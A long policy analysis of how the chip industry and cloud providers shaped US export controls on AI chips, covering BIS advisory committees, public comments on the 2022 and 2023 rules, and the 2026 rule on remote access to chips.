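Nvidia was in contact with the committee at least 15 years before the first chip letters. According to BIS's minutes of February 2007, David Kirk of Nvidia gave members an overview of graphics processors and told them the chips would soon handle double-precision (64-bit) numbers. This raised the question of how to count the chips in "adjusted peak performance", the measure BIS used to decide which computers were fast enough to control. Nvidia wanted to help work that out.

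Non-members could also present, as a speaker from the American Civil Liberties Union did at ISTAC in 2012. IBM, a major supercomputer maker at the time, is the clearest case of a company with a leading role. Henry Brandt of IBM argued at the February 2007 meeting for removing a software entry from the list, and members re-elected Brandt as co-chair that summer, according to BIS's July 2007 minutes.

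Brandt was still active five years later, and BIS's minutes of November 2012 show in unusual detail what such a member could contribute. Brandt first explained why adjusted peak performance counted only 64-bit arithmetic. A designer could in principle build an enormously powerful 63-bit machine that scored zero, but nobody would, because it would cost too much and existing software wouldn't run on it properly. Shorter numbers were also too imprecise for the uses that worried governments. This was a reasonable argument about supercomputers in 2012, but much AI computation uses 16-bit numbers. The old measure would have ignored the 16-bit performance that later made the A100 so valuable and that BIS's 2022 test counted.

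Brandt then presented a proposal to abolish nearly all the controls on high-performance computers. The processors, memory and storage in a supercomputer were already free of effective controls, Brandt argued, so only its special links between processors still separated it from an uncontrolled cluster of ordinary machines. Those links were becoming rarer, and standard ones were catching up. The working group behind the proposal expected "political resistance" and suggested raising the limits as a fallback. The minutes record only that the group would discuss the idea with BIS. (Brandt also advised the committee to keep an eye on supercomputing in the public cloud.)

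Much less information is available about later membership. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, hosted ISTAC's July 2019 meeting at its San Diego offices, according to the Federal Register's July 2019 notice. In January 2020 the committee heard an industry presentation called "AI Chips", but the Federal Register's January 2020 notice didn't name the speaker. Microsoft had two export compliance employees on a sister committee for sensors and lasers, according to BIS's page for that committee. But BIS's page for ISTAC has only the words "Coming soon" where the members' names would be. BIS's website and the published agendas therefore don't show whether Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft or Google had a seat when the agency wrote its 2022 and 2023 rules.

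The public agendas don't show what ISTAC advised on those rules either. The February 2022 agenda included an "Industry Presentation" with no subject, and the April 2022 agenda consisted of working group reports, Wassenaar ideas and old business. The agenda for November 2022, the first meeting after BIS published the original chip rule, listed only introductions, working group reports and old business. In May 2023 someone from industry did present an "Analysis of Chinese military access to AI hardware". BIS published the notice for the November 2023 meeting on October 17, the day it announced the new chip test, but the public agenda didn't mention the test.

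Committee members may have discussed the limits at length in closed sessions, where BIS would normally raise a draft. Or BIS may have written both rules without them, relying on other departments, classified information and direct conversations with companies. BIS regulations require detailed minutes that record who attended and what the committee concluded, and they make committee records available to the public, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. But BIS's *TAC Meeting Schedule* for 2025 includes minutes for only three meetings, none of them ISTAC's.

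### Open sessions of less than a minute

In 2025 BIS began to withdraw from even the public part of these meetings. In March Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency, told employees to limit their conversations with companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns*. In June a BIS employee mentioned at an open session that the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The disclosure alarmed exporters, and industry observers noticed a change in the committees afterwards.

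BIS told some members that it would limit most open sessions to 15 minutes, hold them only online, and require officials to get approval from senior leadership before giving updates. But at five committee meetings in a row, the public part lasted less than a minute, and BIS muted everyone who had dialled in. One session in September took 36 seconds. Going by the agency's calendar, the five must have included ISTAC's meeting of August 27 and 28. BIS had announced in the Federal Register that members of the public could speak at that meeting if time allowed.

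Trade lawyers and former officials objected to muting the public, and several of the former officials doubted that it complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs such committees. Matthew Borman, who had left a senior post at BIS earlier that year after more than three decades there, said the open sessions let the agency hear from people without a seat on the committees. He said the only other established way to have that dialogue was through written comments on rules. Another former official recalled useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had phoned in.

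Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant, was less sure that the open sessions had been useful. Senior BIS officials rarely came, and it was unclear whether the agency acted on what it heard. In June, at one of the last long sessions, Laird had asked BIS to replace or formally revoke the AI diffusion rule, but she never got an answer.

Companies had trouble reaching BIS by other routes too. Lawyers complained of unanswered calls and e-mails and a large backlog of licence applications. Timura and Toussaint (2026) also reported in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that BIS had cut back communication between its staff and industry.

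At first the restrictions mainly hurt companies without a seat, since committee members could still attend the closed sessions. Then BIS cancelled all seven committee meetings scheduled from October to December, as its 2025 calendar shows. A government shutdown that lasted until November 12 may explain most of the cancellations, but not that of the December meeting. ISTAC had met only twice that year.

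### Two committees in place of six

BIS had six technical advisory committees in 2025. In 2026 it reduced the list on its page *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* to two, one for emerging technology and a new one for deregulation and simplification. It removed ISTAC and the committees for materials, sensors, transport and regulatory procedures from the list. BIS gave no reason there and scheduled no further meetings. Its page for the deregulation committee has "Coming soon" in place of a description and a list of members.

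It isn't clear whether BIS has formally abolished the missing committees. The Department of Commerce's list, *Federal Advisory Committees*, still includes all six and omits the new one. It marks other bodies as terminated, including an export subcommittee of the President's Export Council that ended in September 2025. ISTAC's charter was due to run until June 2027 unless the government ended it early, and BIS's regulations require it to consult a committee before terminating it.

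The emerging-technology committee probably survived because Congress requires it. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, renewed in August 2026, cites the 2018 export control law as its basis. The same law exempts the committee from the usual requirements to hold open meetings, let the public take part and make records available. These exemptions matter more now that this is the only committee listed on BIS's page with a mandate to assess technology.

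| | Information Systems charter, 2025 | Emerging Technology charter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum members | 60 | 50 |
| Security clearance | Secret | Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence, or the Energy Department's equivalent |
| Annual cost | $53,182 | $27,498 |
| Staff support | 0.3 of a year | 0.3 of a year |
| Open-meeting rules | Apply | Do not apply |
| Members' role | Representatives | Representatives |

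Members without the full clearance may take part in work at the level they already hold. All members must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The charter calls for expertise in advanced computing and AI, among many other fields, but the committee's main task is to identify technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. ISTAC, by contrast, worked on matters such as setting a memory-bandwidth limit for a chip already on sale.

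The committee had met on June 2, two months before the new charter. BIS planned 15 minutes in public and up to six and a half hours in private, according to the Federal Register (2026). BIS encouraged participants to name technologies that the government did not yet control but should. Company representatives have a reason to hesitate before naming their employers' upcoming products, because controls could restrict sales.

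### A proposal for equal thirds

In April 2026 Representative Michael McCaul introduced H.R. 8284, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), which would change who gives the advice. The bill as introduced would require eight committees, including one for semiconductors, AI and other computing. Each would have equal numbers of national security experts, industry specialists and academics, serving three-year terms. The committees would have to meet at least every 120 days and assess developments in their fields at least once a year for Congress and the four departments that handle export licences.

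The bill would require BIS to publish the members' names and send Congress the minutes of every meeting within 30 days. BIS would not have to hold the meetings in public, and members would have to sign nondisclosure agreements. Many is-informed letters would also lapse unless the government published them or turned them into regulations.

McCaul argued that for too long the committees had been "made up solely of industry voices", according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). This was an exaggeration, since BIS's 2023 recruitment notice described members from industry, academia and government, and the sensors committee included an official from the University of Central Florida. But no existing rule guarantees outsiders a third of the seats, let alone two thirds. *Action Alert* (2026), by the advocacy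 group FDD Action, supported the bill and argued that the reform would make the committees more useful to policymakers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) marked up the bill that month and, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, voted 43 to 1 to send an amended version to the full House. In June, McCaul also submitted similar committee provisions to the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment.

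The equal split would probably bring in people with less reason to want higher limits, but that depends on who counts as a national security expert, and the original text doesn't define the term. A former defence official who now consults for chip companies could presumably qualify, as could a professor whose laboratory relies on funding from those companies.

### Expert advice behind closed doors

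Company engineers can tell BIS things few others can, such as whether anyone can reliably measure a proposed limit or whether its wording covers the wrong products. At the 2012 meeting, industry proposed correcting the definition of a "pulse" and changing a limit on signal generators to match how real instruments behave. Changes like these can make a control easier for everyone to apply.

The same list of proposals also shows the weakness of relying on such advice. An agency that hears mainly from exporters will get many more suggestions for removing controls than for adding them. Six of the 12 proposals would have deleted a control outright, including those on supercomputers and microprocessor technology, and none would have added one. Some of the deletions were surely sensible (one concerned magnetic tape recorders that hard drives were replacing), and the list came from a single meeting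 a decade before the AI chip rules.

BIS has good reasons to close part of a meeting. Companies won't describe unreleased products in public, and if BIS openly discussed lowering a limit, Chinese buyers could stockpile chips before the change took effect. But closing a meeting doesn't fully protect a company's secrets, because its competitors may have representatives in the room. A company with sensitive information would do better to take it directly to BIS, which the regulations explicitly allow.

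Closed sessions give every member early knowledge of what the government is considering. Nondisclosure agreements forbid members to pass it on, but people such as export compliance managers can't forget it when they go back to advising their employers. Competitors without a seat get no such warning. There is no public evidence that a chip company exploited a seat in this way, but the public record is so sparse that there probably wouldn't be any if one had. BIS could fix much of this by publishing members' names and edited minutes while keeping the sensitive discussions closed.

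The largest chip companies probably did not rely mainly on the committees to influence export controls. When the government agreed in July 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, ISTAC had met only once that year. Smaller exporters and outside experts had more to lose from the committee's disappearance.

In March 2026 President Trump appointed Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, to a different advisory body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, PC Gamer reported. The first 13 members also included Google co-founder Sergey Brin and two senior executives of Oracle, another large cloud provider, but only one professor. The council advises the president on science and technology policy, including national security, and can ask the heads of departments for technical information. It doesn't draft or review entries on the control list. Su had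 also served on President Biden's council, and BIS still restricted AMD's MI250 in 2022.

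## Written comments on the rules

Anyone can send BIS a written comment on a chip rule, and BIS publishes most of these comments, unlike its advisory committees' closed discussions. But companies can usually comment only after BIS has issued a binding rule.

### Why the rule comes before the comments

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing a final version. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS gave two reasons why this requirement did not apply. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules, and the Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception for any "military or foreign affairs function". Since BIS didn't have to publish a draft, it also didn't have to analyse the rule's effects on small businesses. The 2018 act also blocks most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure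 Act, so companies have little recourse if BIS ignores them.

BIS invited comments on its October 2022 and October 2023 chip rules, but it issued both as interim final rules, which let it start enforcement before the comment period ended, as GAO noted. BIS extended the comment deadline for the 2022 rule from December 12 to January 31, 2023, by which time companies had been complying for more than three months. The 2023 rule took effect on November 17. Its original comment deadline was December 18, according to law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, but BIS extended it to January 17, 2024. In January 2026, BIS issued a final rule without asking for comments. That rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, opened case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips.

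The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main US trade group for chip companies, objected to this order of events in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) ("IFR" stands for interim final rule). It wanted BIS to publish significant rules as drafts first, arguing that the government did not fully understand much about technology and supply chains. It also pointed out that in 2018 BIS had listed "AI chipsets" among the emerging technologies it was studying under a part of the law that requires a comment period. BIS used a different legal authority for the 2022 rule.

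BIS answered that it had not first published most of its rules as drafts. It had published drafts during an earlier reform, but those covered goods that were already controlled, so there was no hurry. It told another commenter that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. However, buyers have no reason to stockpile ahead of a rule that only makes corrections or clarifications.

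### What the chip industry asked for

The docket for the 2022 rule lists 49 comments. BIS treated 43 as responsive and sorted them into 78 topics. The October 2023 rule drew 41 comments. Some commenters supported the controls or wanted them tightened, and one warned that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad.

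SIA says its members earn more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, so they must include Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Its comments therefore show what these competitors could agree to ask for, but not which company cared most about each request. Based on the list in *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), SIA had filed at least six comments on the chip rules by March 2025.

SIA's comment of January 13, 2023 was mostly about chip factories, but it raised several points about AI chips. SIA asked BIS to clarify whether the performance limits would stay fixed, since ordinary laptops, phones and even cars might eventually exceed them, and what evidence could overcome the presumption of denial, such as proof that a buyer would use the chips only for healthcare, gaming or e-commerce. SIA also wanted BIS to license some exports for civilian use if foreign suppliers could provide equally good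 substitutes, which would have loosened the controls.

A year later, SIA commented on AI chips at much greater length in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024). It pointed out missing text in one list entry and asked BIS to explain how an exporter should determine where a customer has its headquarters. It also proposed exempting "mass market" chips, which shops sell from stock without restriction and buyers can install themselves. This exemption could have lifted the restrictions that the October 2023 rule had just placed on powerful gaming chips.

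Requests for clarity are sometimes hard to tell apart from requests for looser rules. BIS set stricter limits on chips designed or marketed for data centres but didn't define "data centre", so companies needed a definition. SIA proposed defining it as a facility that provides "shared access to applications and data" through a complex network. SIA wrote that this would separate shared facilities that train AI models from the many smaller "edge" systems that run them. Chips sold for those smaller systems might then have escaped the stricter limits.

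SIA also offered BIS information in 2023, writing that the government lacked data on the economic effects of the controls and that trade associations could collect and anonymise figures from their members. BIS agreed to invite public input for its next annual report to Congress. Such figures would help BIS, but they would come from companies that wanted to show the controls were costly.

### What BIS accepted and refused

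BIS doesn't name commenters in its replies, but it often repeats their wording, and several of its summaries follow SIA's comment almost phrase for phrase. The requests below came from SIA and other commenters on the 2022 rule.

| Request | Type | BIS's response in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a catch-all phrase covering chips and computers under other list entries | Correction | Accepted; added sub-entries to nine existing entries |
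| Remove an unintended control on related technology | Correction | Accepted |
| Define an "operation" | Clarity | Accepted; introduced TPP |
| Explain how to calculate link speed | Clarity | Removed link speed from the limits |
| License goods that foreign suppliers also offer | Loosening | Accepted in part |
| Exempt a computer containing a single restricted chip | Loosening | Refused |
| Publish drafts first | Procedure | Refused |

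BIS readily accepted corrections. The catch-all phrase had confused companies because an encryption product, for example, could need a licence even if its list entry didn't mention the new control. Several commenters suggested adding either new entries or new paragraphs in existing entries, and BIS chose the paragraphs. This made the rule easier to follow without removing controls on any important chip.

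One commenter asked BIS to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", its measure of link speed, and to explain how to add it up across a chip's inputs and outputs. BIS instead dropped link speed from its new limits. This made the rule stricter, because slow links no longer kept Nvidia's A800 free of the licence requirement.

BIS treated consumer chips more favourably, leaving most chips not meant for data centres out of the AI entry. Officials said this would protect chips for gaming, phones, electric cars and laptops, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*. BIS wanted to keep the entry from gradually spreading to ordinary products, which is close to what SIA had warned about in January. SIA's comment may have helped, but it probably wasn't the only reason, because BIS was also lowering the limits for data-centre chips and would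 have needed some such exclusion anyway. The exclusion did not cover the most powerful gaming chips, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which the 2022 rule had not restricted.

SIA came closest to getting the rules meaningfully loosened with its request about foreign substitutes. In its published reply, BIS promised only to keep reviewing the rules. But in a companion rule issued at the same time, it adopted a presumption of approval for some exports to supercomputer and chip-making projects in China if a foreign product outside BIS's authority could do the same job. It kept the presumption of denial for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China.

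BIS was much less accommodating about the overall reach of the controls. It refused to exempt computers containing a single restricted chip, because companies could then evade the rule by building chips into larger products. One commenter argued that companies' sophisticated compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls, and BIS replied that such programmes only ensure that companies follow the rules as written. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to about 45 countries, although it planned to approve most applications for countries not under a US arms embargo. SIA had asked for narrow controls that allies would share. On October 17, 2023, it warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm American chipmakers and encourage foreign customers to buy elsewhere.

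BIS offered companies a possible way to sell more AI chips to China by asking for designs that would let chips work together in small or medium-sized groups but not in the huge clusters that train the largest models. One example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside it, in at least one direction. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia, Intel and AMD benefit from US move on AI chips* (2023) called the invitation a potential lifeline for the three companies. SIA objected that customers would fear American surveillance and that nobody could realistically track the more than one trillion chips that companies ship each year. This was a weak objection to BIS's example, which concerned only AI chips and limited their connections without tracking them.

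### The notification exception

The October 2023 rule required 25 days' advance notice for some chips under a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exception covered data-centre chips in a band just below the top limits and the most powerful gaming chips. BIS reviewed each notice with other departments and could require a licence. An administration official described this as a quicker way to handle "gray-zone" chips than a full licence application. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year.

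SIA complained in January 2024 that the exception was "effectively a new license requirement", and the US-China Business Council asked BIS to make it "a true license exception". Their complaint had merit, since BIS itself described the system in a paperwork filing as "a prior notification and approval process". BIS judged each notice on factors such as the chip, the quantity and the buyer, and had no plans to publish a list of eligible chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*. The exception was still better for exporters than applying for a licence under a presumption of denial.

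SIA proposed that BIS review a chip and its buyer once and then, where appropriate, accept annual reports instead of further notices. It also wanted the exception to cover data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800 even if their performance density was above the top limit. BIS had said it introduced the density limit to stop buyers from combining smaller chips, but SIA saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" to exclude those data-centre chips.

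BIS answered some of these requests in April 2024, mostly on practical details:

- SIA had asked when one notice could cover several shipments. BIS said that it could if the item and buyer were the same and the total stayed within the stated value and quantity, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024).
- SIA had said that exporters couldn't know future quantities when a customer was still testing samples. BIS let them use estimates, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Commerce Department expands and clarifies the controls*.
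- SIA had asked BIS to consider contracts or letters of intent in place of purchase orders. BIS still required a purchase order for every shipment.
- SIA had asked for a definition of a data centre. BIS did not explain what "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" meant, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

SIA filed another comment, *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), on April 29, the last day for comments on that rule.

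The notices also give BIS information it would otherwise have to seek out. Exporters must state the chip's processing performance and performance density, how it is marketed, the parties to the sale, the volume, the value and the expected use, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024). In the April 2024 rule, BIS also asked for a data sheet or other documents showing what the designer intended the chip for. An exporter might not know the performance density, for example if it sells complete servers, and can then authorise BIS to contact the chip's designer or manufacturer.

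BIS can therefore learn about a chip and its first Chinese customers before the first shipment. If it received 3,000 such notices a year, it could see which kinds of chips companies were developing near its limits and how many they expected to sell. But it gets notices only for chips inside the notification band, and Nvidia's H20 fell just below that band. Companies also didn't have to include memory bandwidth in the performance figures they reported, although a chip's data sheet would normally list it.

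### How far the comments show influence

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies made to those rules. Agencies tended to change their final rules as business commenters wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. Business also had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

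The chip rules only partly fit this pattern. Business commenters won many corrections and a few concessions, but the largest changes in October 2023 went against them. Counting accepted requests would be misleading, since fixing a cross-reference would count as much as extending controls to dozens of countries.

Yackee and Yackee could also compare each final rule with a published draft. BIS published no drafts of the chip rules, so there is no way to see whether companies had already persuaded officials to remove something. The October 2022 rule can serve as a baseline for the 2023 changes, but BIS learned a lot in the year between, including how useful the A800 was for training AI models, so a change that matches a comment may have had another cause.

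Companies can influence a rule in ways that the written comments don't show. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied lobbying at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews significant rules before agencies issue them. They found that rules were more likely to change during this review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The October 2023 chip rule was subject to this review.

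BIS's advisory committees also had a part in the chip rules. In its replies to commenters, BIS wrote that it had consulted them before issuing the October 2022 rule and had then "engaged extensively" with them to revise the limits for AI chips. SIA acknowledged the earlier consultation but understood that it had been rushed. BIS also said that it had worked closely with ISTAC, the committee for computers and chips, on the technical note that defines TPP, although ISTAC's public agendas don't show whether it worked on the limits. Several commenters had asked for a clearer calculation, but company representatives on the committee also helped to develop TPP, so the public comments alone don't show all of the industry's influence on it.

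Companies could also keep technical advice out of the public comments. In October 2023, BIS asked how it could refine the AI chip limits to cover only chips that raised concerns about training large AI systems. SIA publicly proposed its mass-market exemption but suggested discussing more precise technical limits in other forums, including ISTAC.

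## Cloud providers and the rules on rented computing power

US chip controls apply when a company ships a chip abroad or hands it to someone else in a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents a chip uses it over the internet, on a machine in, say, Malaysia, and never receives the chip itself. Until November 2026, it could generally do this without a licence, even with chips it could not have bought.

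BIS took this position long before it restricted AI chips. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud service, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under a similar policy for software, a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

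This made sense when the main worry was that a foreign buyer would copy, study or resell the technology, since someone who sees only the results can't do any of those. But an AI developer mostly wants the computation, and can download and keep the finished model after training. The position became especially odd once BIS required licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, because a Chinese company then needed permission to own an H100 in Malaysia but not to rent one there.

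### What the cloud companies stood to gain or lose

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out AI chips in data centres around the world. They would lose customers under a ban on renting to Chinese companies, and would have to investigate whether many others were Chinese-owned. A customer renting 1,000 chips all year would pay about $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate.

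Cloud providers also had a reasonable argument for keeping this business. They can cut off a customer's access to rented chips overnight, which is impossible once the chips themselves are in China. The rent also goes to an American company, which can watch for suspicious use. But a customer that is cut off still keeps any model it has already trained.

Some restrictions could help the American providers, however, by making it harder for rivals to get chips. These rivals include Chinese cloud companies and local operators in places like Singapore. Nvidia, by contrast, earns money whichever data centre buys its chips. The cloud providers and the chipmakers therefore have reason to oppose a general ban together, but to disagree about who should be exempt.

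### The customer checks proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department first tried to address renting in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud providers verify who their customers were. The proposal relied on emergency powers rather than export law, so the 2009 opinion did not block it. President Trump had ordered customer checks in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement to report the training of large models.

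The proposal applied to American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Each provider would have had to:

- establish whether a customer was foreign and, if so, verify its identity and its owners
- keep records such as names, addresses, sources of payment and the internet addresses from which customers connected
- hold its foreign resellers to the same standard
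- certify its procedures to the department every year
- report any deal in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking

The department could have excused providers from the identity checks if they had an approved programme for deterring abuse. It could also have barred or restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

Microsoft had already endorsed the general idea in its May 2023 blueprint for governing AI, which suggested that operators of powerful AI data centres should know their customers, much as banks do. But the government's proposal covered far more than AI data centres. Most cloud customers run websites and databases, and many open an account in minutes with little more than a payment card. Providers would have had to collect personal data from a very large number of them to find a handful of AI developers, which would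 have been expensive and a real loss of privacy. An exemption for small customers would have avoided much of this, because training a large model takes more than a few rented servers.

The reports on training runs posed a harder problem, because the interim definition of which models to report would have missed DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model that most alarmed Washington. Biden's order set that definition, which applied until the department wrote its own. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data centre capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need roughly 50,000 H100s, even at their faster 8-bit speed. V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so even if every H800 had run at full speed throughout, it could not have exceeded 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

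A provider also can't know the total number of operations when it signs a contract. It knows how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, but the customer decides how to use them and might not describe the model at all.

The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs. Trump's 2021 order on customer checks did not depend on Biden's order.

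### Data centres approved in advance

BIS tried offering a benefit in exchange for information in October 2024. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an existing scheme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres in certain countries. Once BIS had approved an operator, American exporters could send it AI chips under a general authorisation without applying for a licence each time.

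In return, operators had to give BIS details of their ownership, their current and expected customers, and their physical and digital security, and agree to let US officials inspect the site. An exporter could tell BIS much less in an ordinary licence application, because it may know little about who will rent the chips. BIS could also ask these questions before the chips arrived, while the operator still wanted its approval.

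The scheme was weak because it only appealed to operators who needed licences. The wider licensing rules BIS introduced in October 2023 did not cover Malaysia or Singapore. An operator there could buy chips freely and rent them to Chinese companies, so it had little reason to volunteer a list of its customers.

BIS updated the scheme in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which also offered large cloud firms a special status.

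### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress wanted to change the law. In July 2023 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the CLOUD AI Act, which would have restricted Chinese companies' remote use of controlled AI chips. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican and one of its sponsors, then proposed the broader Remote Access Security Act. This would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, as it already does exports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for renting computing power, even if no chips were shipped.

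The House passed the bill by voice vote in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Lawler reintroduced it in 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026.

The bill would give BIS a power without requiring the agency to use it, so companies could still argue over thresholds, exemptions and customer checks after the bill became law. The lopsided House vote suggests that most members did not see renting as harmless.

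### What the November 2026 rule does

BIS restricted renting under existing law. Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, as it had with its earlier chip rules. The rule regulates chips according to their eventual use rather than treating rental as an export. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

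"Large" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million across the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. That is high enough to exclude small customers but far lower than the cluster size in Biden's order. A provider can also measure capacity much more easily than the total operations in a training run, because it has to know how many chips it is renting out to bill customers.

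Even so, the threshold doesn't make it impossible to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. The final training run would have taken about five months on 757 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, assuming they worked as efficiently as in DeepSeek's own cluster. That is slow for a company racing its competitors, and it leaves no capacity for the many experiments that come before a final run.

Morrison Foerster described features that make the rule harder to avoid. An operator that bought chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to Chinese customers. A company also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server, although many export rules ignore small amounts of American content.

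BIS will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to sales of the most powerful chips to China. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". This threat suggests that BIS has most leverage over future chip sales, because operators will want Nvidia's next chips, while BIS may struggle to control chips that have already been in Johor for two years.

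The rule also seems to leave a gap inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS wrote in its summary that the new restrictions concern "overseas data centers". A chip that Amazon buys and installs in Virginia goes through none of these steps. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have covered a Chinese company renting that chip, but on this reading the 2026 rule does not.

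### The exemption for American companies

The rule separately requires a licence to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries for any customer, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips going to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the party that exports or transfers the chips has to file them, which may be the chipmaker or server supplier rather than the cloud provider.

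The investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) called this a carve-out for American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. That fairly describes its effect in those five countries. Microsoft can add chips in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption removes the licence requirement based on where the chips are going, but the one based on Chinese customers still applies, so Microsoft can't rent unlimited computing power to Chinese companies.

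The exemption has a plausible security reason, since BIS can more easily investigate and punish American companies. The large providers presumably wanted it too, but that doesn't prove they obtained it by lobbying. Officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. If so, a cloud company that wanted to influence this one would have had to approach officials other than the agency's technical staff.

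Companies had some warning of the rule. At the end of August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that the government might restrict remote use of chips and that cloud providers in Southeast Asia could face more compliance work. The rule came out 11 weeks later, the week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned.

### The early response

Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggested that they consider challenging the threshold and the method for adding up capacity across sites, either directly or through trade associations. It also called some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Providers had relied on BIS's published opinions for years, so they have good reason to resist any suggestion that they should have had licences all along. In May 2025, BIS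 had given a narrower warning that a licence might be necessary if a provider knew its customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure covers about two weeks. Some of those deals may have been cancelled or delayed for other reasons, and delayed deals may still go ahead once operators get licences. Still, the figure suggests that Chinese demand for rented chips gave companies a financial reason to oppose the rule.

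SemiAnalysis also expected that Chinese developers might train models at home and use foreign data centres for inference. The threshold covers both, but inference is much easier to spread across many small data centres, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data with each other as the chips in a training run do.

### What only the provider can see

BIS can apply its threshold only if it knows who is renting the chips and how many they use. The provider has most of that information but can't see all of it.

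| Fact | What the provider knows | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the account | Contract and payment records | Demand the records |
| Who ultimately owns the customer | What the customer discloses and company registers show | Compare with registers and intelligence |
| How many chips the customer uses | Billing and scheduling data | Demand the data and compare it with the chips on site |
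| What the chips are computing | Patterns of use, but often not the model or data | Question the customer, or inspect the software if allowed |
| What the customer rents elsewhere | Usually nothing | Combine records from many providers |

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and check that nobody has smuggled them out, but can't see who is using them, because a customer in Shanghai can use them remotely. To identify customers, BIS needs the operator's records. An operator that wanted to hide a customer could alter those records or let a shell company sign the contract. A shell company registered in Singapore with a local director would look like an ordinary customer until somebody traced its owners.

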